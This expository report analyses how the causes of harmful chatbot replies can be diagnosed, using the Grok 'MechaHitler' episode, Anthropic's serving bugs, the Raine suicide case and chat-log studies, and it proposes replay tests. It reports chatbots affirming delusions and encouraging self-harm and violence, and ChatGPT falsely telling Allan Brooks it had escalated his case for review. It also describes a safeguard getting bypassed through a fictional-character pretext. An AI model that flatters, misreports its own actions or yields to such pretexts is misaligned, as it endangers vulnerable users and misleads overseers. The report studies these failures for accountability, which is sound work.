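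The next incident was harder to diagnose because no instruction mentioned the subject of the offensive posts. Late on 7 July, an update to the code around Grok brought back a set of outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without prompting. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said it had traced the cause to three lines through ablations, experiments in which engineers remove parts of a system to see which ones matter. The lines instructed Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that they had made Grok favour engaging replies over its stated values and reinforce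 whatever was already in a thread, including hate speech.

xAI's diagnosis deserves more trust than observers' early guess about a line in GPT-4o's prompt, because it came from experiments, although the statement gives no rates of extremist replies with and without each line.

Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces Musk's post of 12 July, in which he said he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". If he was right, part of the cause lay in training.

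Both explanations can be true. If removing a line from the prompt stops a behaviour, the line was necessary for it, but perhaps not sufficient. Many models could follow an instruction to be blunt and match the tone of a thread without praising Hitler. A fuller test would run the old and new instructions on both Grok and another company's model. If only Grok with the old instructions produced extremist replies, the prompt and the model would both have been necessary.

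Search results can also influence a model from outside, since they enter its context. In mid-July, xAI changed the prompts for its newer Grok 4 model, adding an instruction not to trust third-party sources on the web or X about Grok's identity or behaviour. Willison (2025) links this instruction to the model's habit of giving its surname as Hitler, which it had presumably picked up from coverage of the first failure.

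### Faults in serving

Between August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure intermittently made Claude's replies worse. The complaints were about quality rather than harm, but the episode is the best publicly documented example of how such a fault looks to people in different positions.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that one bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater impact in the last week. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests were affected in the worst hour. Anthropic first took the problem for normal variation. Claude ran on three kinds of hardware and the symptoms differed between them,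 so a common explanation was hard to see. Users' detailed reports helped the engineers isolate the bugs.

Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, lists three faults. One sent ordinary requests to servers meant for very long contexts. Another corrupted the output; Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) mentions stray characters from the wrong language. The third affected the step that picks out the most probable next tokens on Google's TPU chips. This last bug can easily be mistaken for random error because an unlikely token appears in the text, as it would after an unlucky draw, even though the cause is software that mishandled the probabilities.

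Some invented figures show the difference between what someone reading the logs sees and what a user sees. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, sends 1 percent of them to faulty servers, and records which server wrote each reply.

| Servers | Requests | Bad replies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 990,000 | 990 | 0.1% |
| Faulty | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,990 | 0.2% |

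A user who receives a bad reply and tries again will probably reach a healthy server and get a good one, so the failure looks like bad luck. Someone at the company might notice that the overall failure rate has doubled, but sorting the failures by topic or conversation length would not explain why. Sorting them by server would show a hundredfold difference in failure rates.

Anthropic's routing was also "sticky": later requests from an affected user tended to go to the same wrong servers. In the invented service, a user stuck on a faulty server for 20 replies would have an 88 percent chance of at least one bad reply, compared with 2 percent for anyone else. That user might reasonably conclude that the model had changed, while a colleague using the same prompts saw nothing wrong. Sticky routing can also look like a disposition in the statistics, because bad replies cluster in certain conversations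 even though the content of those conversations doesn't cause them.

If an investigator replays a conversation after engineers have repaired a serving fault, the bad reply will rarely recur, so the usual test will misclassify it as random error. Kellogg also presumes that the long-context servers ran a differently trained version of the model. If so, the investigator would be testing a different model from the one the affected users talked to.

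### Written policy

A harmful reply may also follow from a company's written rules for how its model should behave. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, make this argument against OpenAI. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that the company replaced a rule requiring refusal with one requiring continued engagement.

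In 2022, OpenAI's guidelines required a refusal such as "I can't answer that" when a user requested self-harm content. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced them with the first Model Spec, which said that the assistant should give users a space to feel heard and should not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off a new list of disallowed content and instead covered it in a section on taking extra care in risky situations. In *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025), Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, says, "If you give a computer contradictory rules, there are going to be problems." He argues that the rules conflicted because the model had to keep talking about self-harm without enabling it.

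The text of the rules supports only part of this. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* still forbids the assistant to encourage or enable self-harm. In one example, a user asks for suicide methods. A sympathetic refusal with a crisis line is labelled compliant, and a list of methods is labelled a violation. The prohibition has "platform" authority, which users and developers cannot override, while the advice never to quit the conversation has only "user" authority. Under the written rules, the prohibition therefore takes precedence if they conflict. The 2022 rule was also narrower than the complaint suggests, since it covered content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, not all discussion of suicide. If ChatGPT gave Raine information about methods, as the complaint alleges, it broke the policy in force.

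The family has a better argument about how a policy reaches a model. In 2024 OpenAI said it intended to use the Model Spec as guidelines for researchers and trainers working on reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rater can easily see whether a reply is warm and keeps the conversation open, but whether it enables self-harm may depend on something the user disclosed weeks earlier. Raters could therefore reward engagement more reliably than restraint, even if the Model Spec ranks restraint higher. Nobody has shown that this happened with GPT-4o, but it would resemble the way mild preferences for agreement produce sycophancy. The written policy would then have caused a disposition, so both labels would be correct.

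The dates are weaker evidence of the cause than the complaint implies. The lawyers' *News Alert* (2025) reports that the share of Raine's chats containing self-harm language rose from 1.6 percent in January 2025 to 17 percent in April, and attributes the increase to the February revision. But according to the complaint, ChatGPT was already discussing methods in January. Raine's crisis was also deepening over those months, which would have raised the figure under any policy. And a revised document affects replies only after the company has trained or instructed a model to follow it. Giving the same conversations to model versions from before and after each revision would be a far better test.

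Jungco (2025), in *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*, reports that OpenAI did not comment on the specifics of the amended complaint but said it continuously refines its systems. The family says OpenAI made the changes to increase engagement. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI had presented the February revision as a defence of intellectual freedom, within limits. Gülen (2025), in *New ChatGPT rules target self-harm and sexual role play*, reports that the company changed the rules again in December 2025, this time to strengthen protection for users aged 13 to 17.

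The complaint also disputes that drift was the main problem. It calls OpenAI's explanation that safeguards weaken in long conversations a "distraction" from the policy change, and says that ChatGPT often gave Raine no warning even in a first exchange. If the logs confirm this, drift cannot explain those replies. Elsewhere the complaint relies on drift, citing OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-4o scored 100 percent on single prompts about self-harm instructions but 73.5 percent in dialogues of several turns. Both claims can be true, since a model can fail early in a conversation because of its training and fail more often as the conversation continues.

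### Did the user get round the safeguards?

In its formal answer to the lawsuit, filed in November 2025, OpenAI attributes much of the cause to Raine's conduct, blaming his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (quoted by TechSpot). Its lawyers say that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* notes that the terms of use prohibit bypassing safety measures. According to Carrier Management (2025), the lawyers also say that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

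OpenAI also argues that Raine had significant risk factors for years before he used the chatbot and that the chatbot did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). A person's history may be relevant to why he died, but it does not explain why a model wrote a particular reply.

Edelson called the filing "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of blaming a teenager for using ChatGPT as the company had programmed it to behave. The complaint also describes the disguise differently. It alleges that ChatGPT first answered an undisguised question about methods, then offered to help with the subject if Raine was asking for a piece of writing, while acknowledging that his reasons might be personal. When it resisted a follow-up question, he said he was building a character, and it answered. If this is accurate, Raine did mislead the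 chatbot, but with an excuse it had supplied, and the deception cannot explain the earlier answer. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively, so the full transcripts are important for judging this account.

The hundred referrals support both sides. They show that a safeguard often worked, but also that the danger was repeatedly recognisable and that evidence of it was building up in his chat history.

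Whether persistence counts as misuse depends on what the user is doing. People in distress ask again, reword the question, take back what they said and insist that they are fine, and they can do all of this without intending to defeat a safeguard. Salmani and Lewis's simulated user made replies much less safe within a few turns without using technical tricks. A product that fails under that much pressure will also fail some people who don't realize they are applying it.

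The word "unforeseeable" is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence. The company has written that emotional distress exists in every society and that, as its user base grows, some ChatGPT conversations will involve it. It plainly expected suicidal users, since it trains ChatGPT to refer people who express suicidal intent to a hotline and includes sample conversations with them in its Model Spec. A clause in the terms of use that forbids suicidal users to ask about suicide offers little protection, because they are the least likely to follow it.

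A false story makes the cause harder to classify. A novelist and a person in danger can send the same sentence, and a model that refused both would fail the novelist, so the judgment depends on the rest of the context. If a user opens a new session with no stored memories and convincingly poses as a writer, the model has no information that contradicts the story, and the user's conduct explains much of the result. If the user has already expressed suicidal intent in the same conversation, a safeguard is poor if a single sentence about a character can bypass it.

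An investigator can estimate how much a user's pretext mattered by replaying the conversation without it. Suppose the model gives a harmful reply in 60 percent of replays with the pretext. If the rate falls to 1 percent without it, the pretext accounts for most of the harmful replies. If the rate falls only to 45 percent, the model would often have failed anyway. Even a large drop doesn't settle whether the product should have withstood the pretext, which is a judgement about design. A product can reasonably be expected to withstand persistence and rewording by a distressed user, but encoded text or a jailbreak copied from the internet is much closer to misuse.

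| Outside cause | Most easily mistaken for | Evidence that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Changed system prompt | Disposition | The behaviour starts with an edit and stops when engineers undo it |
| Serving fault | Random error | Failures cluster by server and date |
| Written policy | Disposition that nobody intended | The rules call for the behaviour, and it changes in versions trained on revised rules |
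| Persistence or disguise by the user | Drift | Equally long conversations without the pressure or pretext stay safe |

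## What do incident reports and chat logs show about causes?

An investigator needs records to tell a changed prompt or a faulty server from a fault in the model, and usually only the company holds them. Outsiders can instead use public databases, which collect incidents mostly from the news, and chat logs that some users and families have shared. The databases contain very little about causes. The logs contain much more, but almost all of them come from people who had already come to harm.

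### What the databases record

The AI Incident Database's *16-Year-Old Allegedly Received Suicide Method Guidance from ChatGPT Before Death* (2025) covers the death of Adam Raine. The entry consists of a short description, a date, eight reports, and lists of the people allegedly harmed and the systems allegedly involved. It lists the systems as "GPT-4o and ChatGPT", which doesn't identify a version, since OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times. It doesn't give a technical cause, the conversation length or the number of users exposed.

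Some of the entry's labels do sound causal. Software has classified the case as "overreliance and unsafe use", with the AI as the responsible entity and the outcome as unintentional. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* explains that a Claude model summarises each incident and chooses such labels. They describe who or what seems responsible, at what stage and with what intent, but not how the harmful replies arose. The intent label is also contentious here, because Raine's parents blame deliberate design choices.

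The AI Incident Database has a separate scheme, *GMF* (Goals, Methods and Failures), that does cover technical causes. Annotators record what a system was for, what technology it used and what probably went wrong. They mark each judgement as "known" or "potential" and attach the passage of the news report that supports it. This is a sensible way to handle thin evidence. However, annotators have listed only 18 incidents with "chatbot" as the known goal, and they have not applied the scheme to the Raine case. The most common known failures are "generalization failure", with 68 incidents, and "unsafe exposure or access", with 47. Neither label indicates whether a reply would recur or whether a long conversation made it more likely.

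*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives an example of how coarse such labels are. Annotators attributed one chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias". With more information, an investigator might have found out whether the instructions to human raters had produced the bias.

Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three groups. System factors, such as training data and the system prompt, stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors include the user's request and any outside information the model reads. Cognitive errors are visible lapses, such as overlooking an important input, though the term doesn't imply a human-like mind. The scheme is for AI agents, which carry out tasks, but it also suits chatbots. A disposition is a system factor, a long history of bad replies is a contextual one, and missing a user's hint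 about suicide is a cognitive error. Chance has no separate group, but the researchers want incident reports to include the temperature and random seed so that others can reconstruct the event, as well as the exact version and, where privacy allows, the activity logs. They point out that neither the AI Incident Database nor the OECD's monitor collects logs or system details.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tracks AI incidents and hazards largely with software. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Two OpenAI models decide which events are AI incidents or hazards, and a third uses three articles to write a summary and assign labels for each. The OECD acknowledges that the results probably cover only a subset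 of all incidents.

They also contain duplicates. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to become a separate entry. The Raine case has at least three entries, so anyone counting entries would count one death at least three times. The OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) dates from the original lawsuit, and its *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025) dates from OpenAI's reply. Its *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) followed when Raine's mother called for new legislation.

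The automatic explanations are unreliable about causes too. In the entry on OpenAI's reply, several include the claim that ChatGPT directly led to the death, although the articles were about the company's denial of this. The same entry includes an article about holiday advertising. The OECD lists *AI Chatbots' Sycophancy Fuels Harmful Delusions and Mental Health Risks* as an incident, but it is a set of research findings rather than an event.

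*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a better reporting form, written for the OECD, with 29 items. Seven are mandatory and cover matters such as the severity and type of harm. The system's version and the steps to reproduce the incident are optional, although those steps would be the most useful item for a replay.

| Information | AI Incident Database (Raine entry) | OECD monitor | OECD reporting form |
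|---|---|---|---|
| Technical cause | None given | None listed | Optional notes on the model and training data |
| Version | Product names only | None listed | Optional |
| Conversation length | None given | None listed | None |
| Users exposed | None given | None listed | Optional number affected and breadth of deployment |

Even a complete form would not give a harm rate, because it counts the people affected but not the people exposed. The number of entries in the AI Incident Database doesn't measure frequency either, because its editors group a new case with an earlier one if the causes, harms and system are the same. They have to judge this from reports that rarely establish a cause.

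### Chat logs from 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, is based on the actual chat logs of 19 people, which contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. *DelusionEval* draws on the same logs.

Some participants answered a survey for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, and journalists referred a few. The researchers left out logs without evidence of delusions, so they selected first for harm and then for delusions in particular. Two participants account for almost half of all messages.

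The team read the logs and listed 53 behaviours, which they refined to 28 codes, 18 for the chatbot and 10 for the user. The codes cover sycophancy, delusional content, the relationship between user and chatbot, self-harm and violence, and the user's mental health. A Gemini model then scored how well each code fitted each message, using the three messages before it as context.

To check the machine's labels, human coders labelled 20 messages for each code, ten that the machine had flagged and ten chosen at random. Agreement between the machine and the human majority was 0.566 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human coders' agreement with one another was 0.613 on a similar scale.

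The machine made 116 false alarms and 8 misses. In the random half of the test, it found the behaviour 49 times, while the humans found it 25 times. Many of the study's percentages are therefore probably too high, though some codes are much more reliable than others. The table gives the average share across participants and how many of the machine's labels the human majority confirmed.

| Chatbot behaviour | Share of chatbot messages | Labels confirmed |
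|---|---|---|
| Affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Ascribes grand significance to the user or the chat | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Summarises what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claims or implies sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

The figure for claims of sentience is among the most reliable. The figure for grand significance would fall to about 12 percent if the humans' verdicts held for all the logs, but 13 labels are too few to justify a correction.

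The paper's introduction puts sycophancy as a whole at more than 80 percent of chatbot messages, while its main chart and Moore and colleagues' summary put it at more than 70 percent. Both figures are high partly because the category is broad and includes summarising what the user has said, which a good listener also does. Neither is comparable with Anthropic's figure of 9 percent for guidance conversations, which is a share of conversations rather than messages.

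Two researchers checked every user message that software had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones. After the suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56.4 percent of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent. After the violent messages, it encouraged violence in 33.3 percent of cases and discouraged it in 16.7 percent. One passage in the paper gives 17 percent for encouragement of violence, but the chart and the summary both give a third, so the 17 percent is probably the discouragement figure, given by mistake.

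That third is also uncertain because it amounts to only about 27 cases, and the human coders confirmed just 3 of the 10 machine labels for encouraging violence that they checked. Only two participants sent five or more of the violent messages. In one of the clearer cases, a user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and talked of killing its staff. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and left retribution as a later option. The logs show that such replies occurred, but they are weak evidence of how often, even among these 19 people.

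### Which behaviours went with long conversations?

Moore and colleagues also tested whether particular behaviours went with longer conversations. For each code they fitted the regression

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (behaviour present) + β₂ × (fraction completed) + ε.

The behaviour term is 1 if the message shows the behaviour and 0 if not, so exp(β₁) is the ratio of the remaining conversation length with the behaviour to that without it. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, conversations went on for more than twice as long. Claims of sentience, false claims about abilities and talk of grand significance were also associated with longer conversations. The researchers suggest that such messages may prolong conversations or result from long ones, and that safeguards may weaken over many turns.

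However, the regression is poor evidence of drift. If two messages come a quarter of the way through their conversations, the one with more messages remaining must belong to the longer conversation. The test therefore mostly shows which behaviours are common in long conversations, rather than whether they become more common as a conversation proceeds. Suppose a chatbot expresses love in one reply out of ten throughout every romantic conversation, and romantic conversations tend to be long. The regression would give a large β₁ even though the chatbot had not drifted. *DelusionEval* is a better test because it varied the amount of history before the same user message.

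The logs count against random error as a general explanation. Every participant received replies in which the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or sentience, though their conversations ranged from faster-than-light travel to screenwriting and career advice. Isolated random errors would not produce the same claims tens of thousands of times. A disposition would produce this repetition, and a system prompt might too. The exported logs can't distinguish the two because the researchers removed hidden system and context messages that could have influenced the replies.

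Some new sessions also included text from earlier ones. One participant asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality and pasted it into many later conversations, revising it along the way. When the same behaviour reappeared, it could have come from the model or from the pasted text.

ChatGPT's exports also contain some evidence about chance that the study did not use. When a user presses "regenerate", the export stores the new reply as a second branch from the same point, and the team had to choose one branch to analyze. Comparing the branches would show how much replies to the same conversation varied, although users probably regenerate more often when they dislike the first reply.

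### Allan Brooks's transcripts

Over nearly a month in May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded a user named Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the world's fate was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). He reports that they run to more than a million words.

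OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic GPT-4o update at the end of April, so that version can't have produced what ChatGPT told Brooks in May. The timing is more consistent with a tendency that the restored version shared, drift over a very long exchange, or both. Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. These flags suggest that the problem was persistent and detectable, but they don't show what started it.

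When Brooks realised he had been misled, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally". It later said that it had submitted several critical flags and that the case was awaiting human review. None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation.

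ChatGPT repeated the promise when Brooks questioned it and again a few hours later. Repetition within one conversation is weak evidence of a disposition, because the first promise was still in the context and the later replies were consistent with it. Adler describes a more informative case, in which another distressed user, who died in April 2025, had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. Two people with no apparent connection got false impressions of the same ability, which suggests a common cause. That cause could be a missing ability, since a model without reliable information about its own functions may say what a helpful assistant would plausibly say.

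Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered about him. When he asked for his report to go to the safety or legal team, he received general advice about errors in ChatGPT's answers. He tried a third time, with files of excerpts, and saw no sign that anyone had examined them. A company may therefore not record an incident as a safety problem even when the user reports it in detail.

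### What is known about the Raine case

Accounts of the Raine case disagree about when he began confiding in ChatGPT. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Encouraged Suicidal Teen Not To Seek Help, Lawsuit Claims* reports that he was doing so from early 2024. Misaligned Mag's *Into the Chatbot Abyss* (2025), an opinion article that cites the complaint, reports that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and began discussing personal matters late that autumn. The AI Incident Database's editors date the first reported conversations about suicidal thoughts to January 2025 and suicide attempts to March. He died on 11 April, and his parents sued on 26 August.

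The parents of a California teenager who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) quotes their claim that this was "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case". Daily Sabah's *Did ChatGPT play role in California teenager's suicide?* quotes their statement that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed". The parents blame ChatGPT's design rather than random error, while OpenAI blames misuse.

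The public can check little of this. The complaint contains only excerpts that the family's lawyers chose, and OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal.

| Claim | Made by | Evidence open to the public |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT discussed methods and helped him plan | Family | Partial transcripts, in the complaint |
| ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times | Family | A count, without the full transcripts |
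| OpenAI's system flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide | Family | A count, without the full transcripts |
| ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times | OpenAI | A count, with the transcripts under seal |
| He disguised his intentions to get past the warnings | OpenAI | Excerpts in the complaint, which the family reads differently |

Some of the 1,275 mentions of suicide may come from the hundred or more referrals that OpenAI counts in its favour, because a reply that recommends a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. To calculate a harm rate for these conversations, an investigator would need to know how many replies followed signs of danger and how many of those were harmful. Neither side has published those numbers.

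If the count of 200 flags is right, OpenAI's software detected the danger many times. But OpenAI told Adler that ChatGPT has no access to such flags, so the model could have continued the conversation unchanged. That would be a fault in how OpenAI connected the model to the flagging software, and it could exist alongside drift or a disposition in the model.

### Why these logs cannot give a harm rate

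All these conversations became available because something had gone wrong. They show what harmful conversations look like, but calculating how often harm occurs also requires the conversations that went well.

Logs from harmed users alone cannot show whether a chatbot's behavior is a warning sign. Suppose a service has a million users, 100 of them suffer a delusional spiral, and the chatbot claimed to be sentient to 90 of those 100. If it made the same claim to only 1 percent of the other users, a spiral would be nearly 900 times as common among people who received the claim as among those who did not. If it made the claim to 90 percent of the others, a spiral would be equally common in both groups, and the claim would not be a warning sign. The logs of the 100 harmed users could be identical in both cases.

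Moore and colleagues accept this limit, saying that their codes describe what happened to their participants but cannot identify a delusional conversation, since many of the behaviours also occur in harmless ones. These sources also support one another less than they seem to, because Brooks helped connect the researchers with participants, so his transcripts and the Stanford-led study come partly from the same network.

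Companies can analyze all their users' conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate that 2.9 percent of conversations with Claude are "affective", a much wider category that includes ordinary advice and companionship.

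Unlike the logs, these figures have a denominator, but they measure how many users were in difficulty, not how the chatbot answered them. Combining them with the logs could produce an estimate that is far too high. If 1,500 people per million show suicidal intent, and chatbots encourage self-harm in 9.9 percent of such cases, about 150 people per million would receive encouragement each week. But the 9.9 percent comes from people selected because their conversations had gone badly. It is also a percentage of messages rather than people, and one person can send many messages.

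The companies' estimates are uncertain too, because the signs they look for are rare. Suppose 700 users per million show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 10,700 people, of whom only one in fifteen would be a true case. Moore and colleagues recommend manual checks and open methods for any such estimate, and note that people may refer to suicide in euphemisms that software misses.

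Researchers can study clinical records, which do not depend on volunteers or on the companies. Moore and colleagues cite a study in which Olsen and colleagues reviewed a large set of psychiatric case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. That search could include people who would never join a support group or call a journalist, but it missed anyone who had not seen a psychiatrist or whose psychiatrist had not noted their chatbot use.

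## How can the cause of a single incident be established?

Someone with the full records of an incident can rerun the conversation, changing one thing at a time, and compare how often each version leads to harm. This combines methods that researchers have used separately to study sampling, long conversations and sycophancy.

### Preserving the evidence

The investigator needs the transcript, the exact model version, the system prompt, any stored memories or search results, the sampling temperature and the settings of any output filter. It also helps to know which server generated the reply, in case a serving fault caused the incident.

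The user can usually export only the visible transcript, so the company has to preserve the rest of the record, and it should do so before anyone has a theory about the cause.

### Replaying the exact conversation

The investigator gives the model everything it had read before the harmful reply, lets it write a new reply, records the result and starts again from the same point. The temperature should match the product's. Before starting, the investigator should write down what will count as harmful, because it is tempting to adjust the definition after seeing the replies.

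Suppose 300 replays produce no harmful reply. If the true harm rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The rate is therefore below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

Suppose that 12 out of 20 replays are harmful. The best estimate of the true rate is 60 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 36 to 81 percent. If the true rate were 36 percent, 12 or more harmful replies would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were 81 percent, 12 or fewer would be just as rare. Twenty replays are enough to reject random error, since even the lower limit is more than a third, but too few to compare one condition with another. With 120 harmful replies out of 200, the interval narrows to about 53 to 67 percent.

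These formulas assume that every trial has the same probability and that no trial affects another. Fresh replays meet these conditions because each starts from the same record, but successive replies within one conversation do not.

The investigator should leave the original harmful reply out of the count, because they picked the conversation for that reply. Selecting conversations this way also partly explains why GPT-4o behaved better in the *DelusionEval* replays than the original chatbots had.

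A result of zero in 300 supports random error only if the replay matches the original conditions. The result would also be zero if the harm came from a saved memory that is missing from the replay, or from a server fault that has since been repaired. To check the match, investigators can also replay some of the harmless turns. If the new replies differ markedly from the recorded ones in length, tone or formatting, something in the set-up is probably wrong.

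### Changing one thing at a time

If the harmful reply recurs often, the next task is to find out what it depends on.

The investigator first cuts everything before the user's last message. A sharp fall in the harm rate supports drift. But the cut removes content as well as length, so two more versions help separate their effects. One replaces the missing turns with harmless conversation of equal length. The other keeps the history but rewrites the chatbot's earlier concessions in neutral terms. If the harm rate stays low with the harmless conversation added, and also falls when only the concessions are rewritten, the model was following its own earlier concessions.

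Next, the investigator replaces the user's stated belief with a neutral stance, for example by having the user ask about an idea that a relative suggested. The investigator must remove the belief from the whole transcript, because a model can infer it from earlier messages. If the harmful replies mostly disappear, the model was following the user's view, which is evidence of sycophancy. If they continue, the model may be unable to recognise the danger.

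The investigator then gives the same record to the model without its system prompt, to earlier and later versions, and to other companies' models. The context is the same for each model, so differences between them point to training.

| Change | If the harm rate falls | If it stays high |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten the history | Drift | Disposition or product setting |
| Make the user's view neutral | Sycophancy | Missing ability, or an error unrelated to the user's view |
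| Remove the system prompt | Product setting | Cause in the model or the conversation |
| Use another version | Disposition of the first version | Disposition that the versions share |

The last step is to search the company's logs for other users in the same situation. The search should include conversations with harmless replies, because a rate cannot be calculated from harmful replies alone. If unrelated users in that situation often received the same kind of harmful reply, a disposition is likely, unless the system prompt or a few faulty servers explain it.

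### An invented incident

A woman with a heart condition has spent six weeks in one conversation with a chatbot about diet and breathing exercises. At turn 12 she mentions skipping a dose of her medicine, and the chatbot praises her for listening to her body. It says similar things several times later. At turn 70 she writes that she feels cured and will stop taking her tablets that night. The chatbot congratulates her, and four days later she is in hospital.

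The company preserves the record, including a system prompt that tells the model to be encouraging and not to lecture. The server logs show no fault. An investigator then runs 200 replays in each of several conditions and counts the replies that endorse the user's decision.

| Condition | Harmful replies out of 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact record | 84 | 42% |
| Last message only | 8 | 4% |
| 70 turns about gardening, then the last message | 10 | 5% |
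| Full history, with the chatbot's earlier praise made neutral | 30 | 15% |
| Full history, with the woman's enthusiasm removed | 6 | 3% |
| Exact record, without the instruction to be encouraging | 54 | 27% |
| Exact record, previous model version | 20 | 10% |
| Exact record, next model version | 12 | 6% |

The exact record gives a rate between about 35 and 49 percent, so the reply was not a random error, although the woman would have received a better one more than half the time. The rate rose from 4 to 42 percent over the conversation, which is drift. The gardening turns did not raise the rate in this way, so the drift came from the content of the history, especially the chatbot's own praise.

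The model rarely endorsed the plan when the woman showed no enthusiasm for it, so it could evidently identify the danger, but it went along with her anyway. This response was sycophantic, a tendency that was much stronger in this version of the model than in the versions before and after it.

In the logs, the investigator finds 1,500 other conversations in which users of this version said they would stop taking a prescribed medicine. The chatbot endorsed the decision in 90 of them, or 6 percent. The rate was 25 percent in the 200 conversations where it had earlier praised the user for going without the medicine, and 3 percent in the other 1,300. The pattern from the replays therefore holds in other users' conversations too.

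The incident had more than one cause. This version was disposed to support a decision that the user was happy about. Its own earlier praise made that support more likely as the conversation went on, and the system prompt increased the likelihood further.

Dividing the blame into percentages would be a mistake. Removing the woman's enthusiasm lowered the rate by 39 points, neutralising the praise by 27 and deleting the instruction by 15. These add up to 81 points, almost twice the 42 to be explained, because many of the harmful replies needed more than one of the causes. Each figure is the reduction from one change with everything else kept the same. Deleting the instruction would have prevented about 36 percent of the harmful replies, but nobody can tell whether the reply she received would have been among them.

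The number of replays also matters. With 200 replays in each condition, the 15-point effect of the instruction has a margin of error of about 9 points. With 20 in each condition, the margin would have been about 29 points, and the investigator could easily have concluded that the system prompt was harmless.

### How safety engineers sort failures

Engineers who design safety systems for industrial equipment have sorted failures by cause for decades. Their main international standard, IEC 61508, separates random hardware failures from systematic ones, the distinction that Khlaaf draws for AI. Engineers can induce a systematic failure by simulating its cause, according to a note in the standard that Ladkin (2018) quotes in *Systematic and random error in systems*. Replay relies on the same principle.

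In the standard, "random" has a narrower meaning than in statistics. Ladkin says it means "that your kit breaks." The standard classes all software failures as systematic, which would include chatbot errors that are random in the statistical sense.

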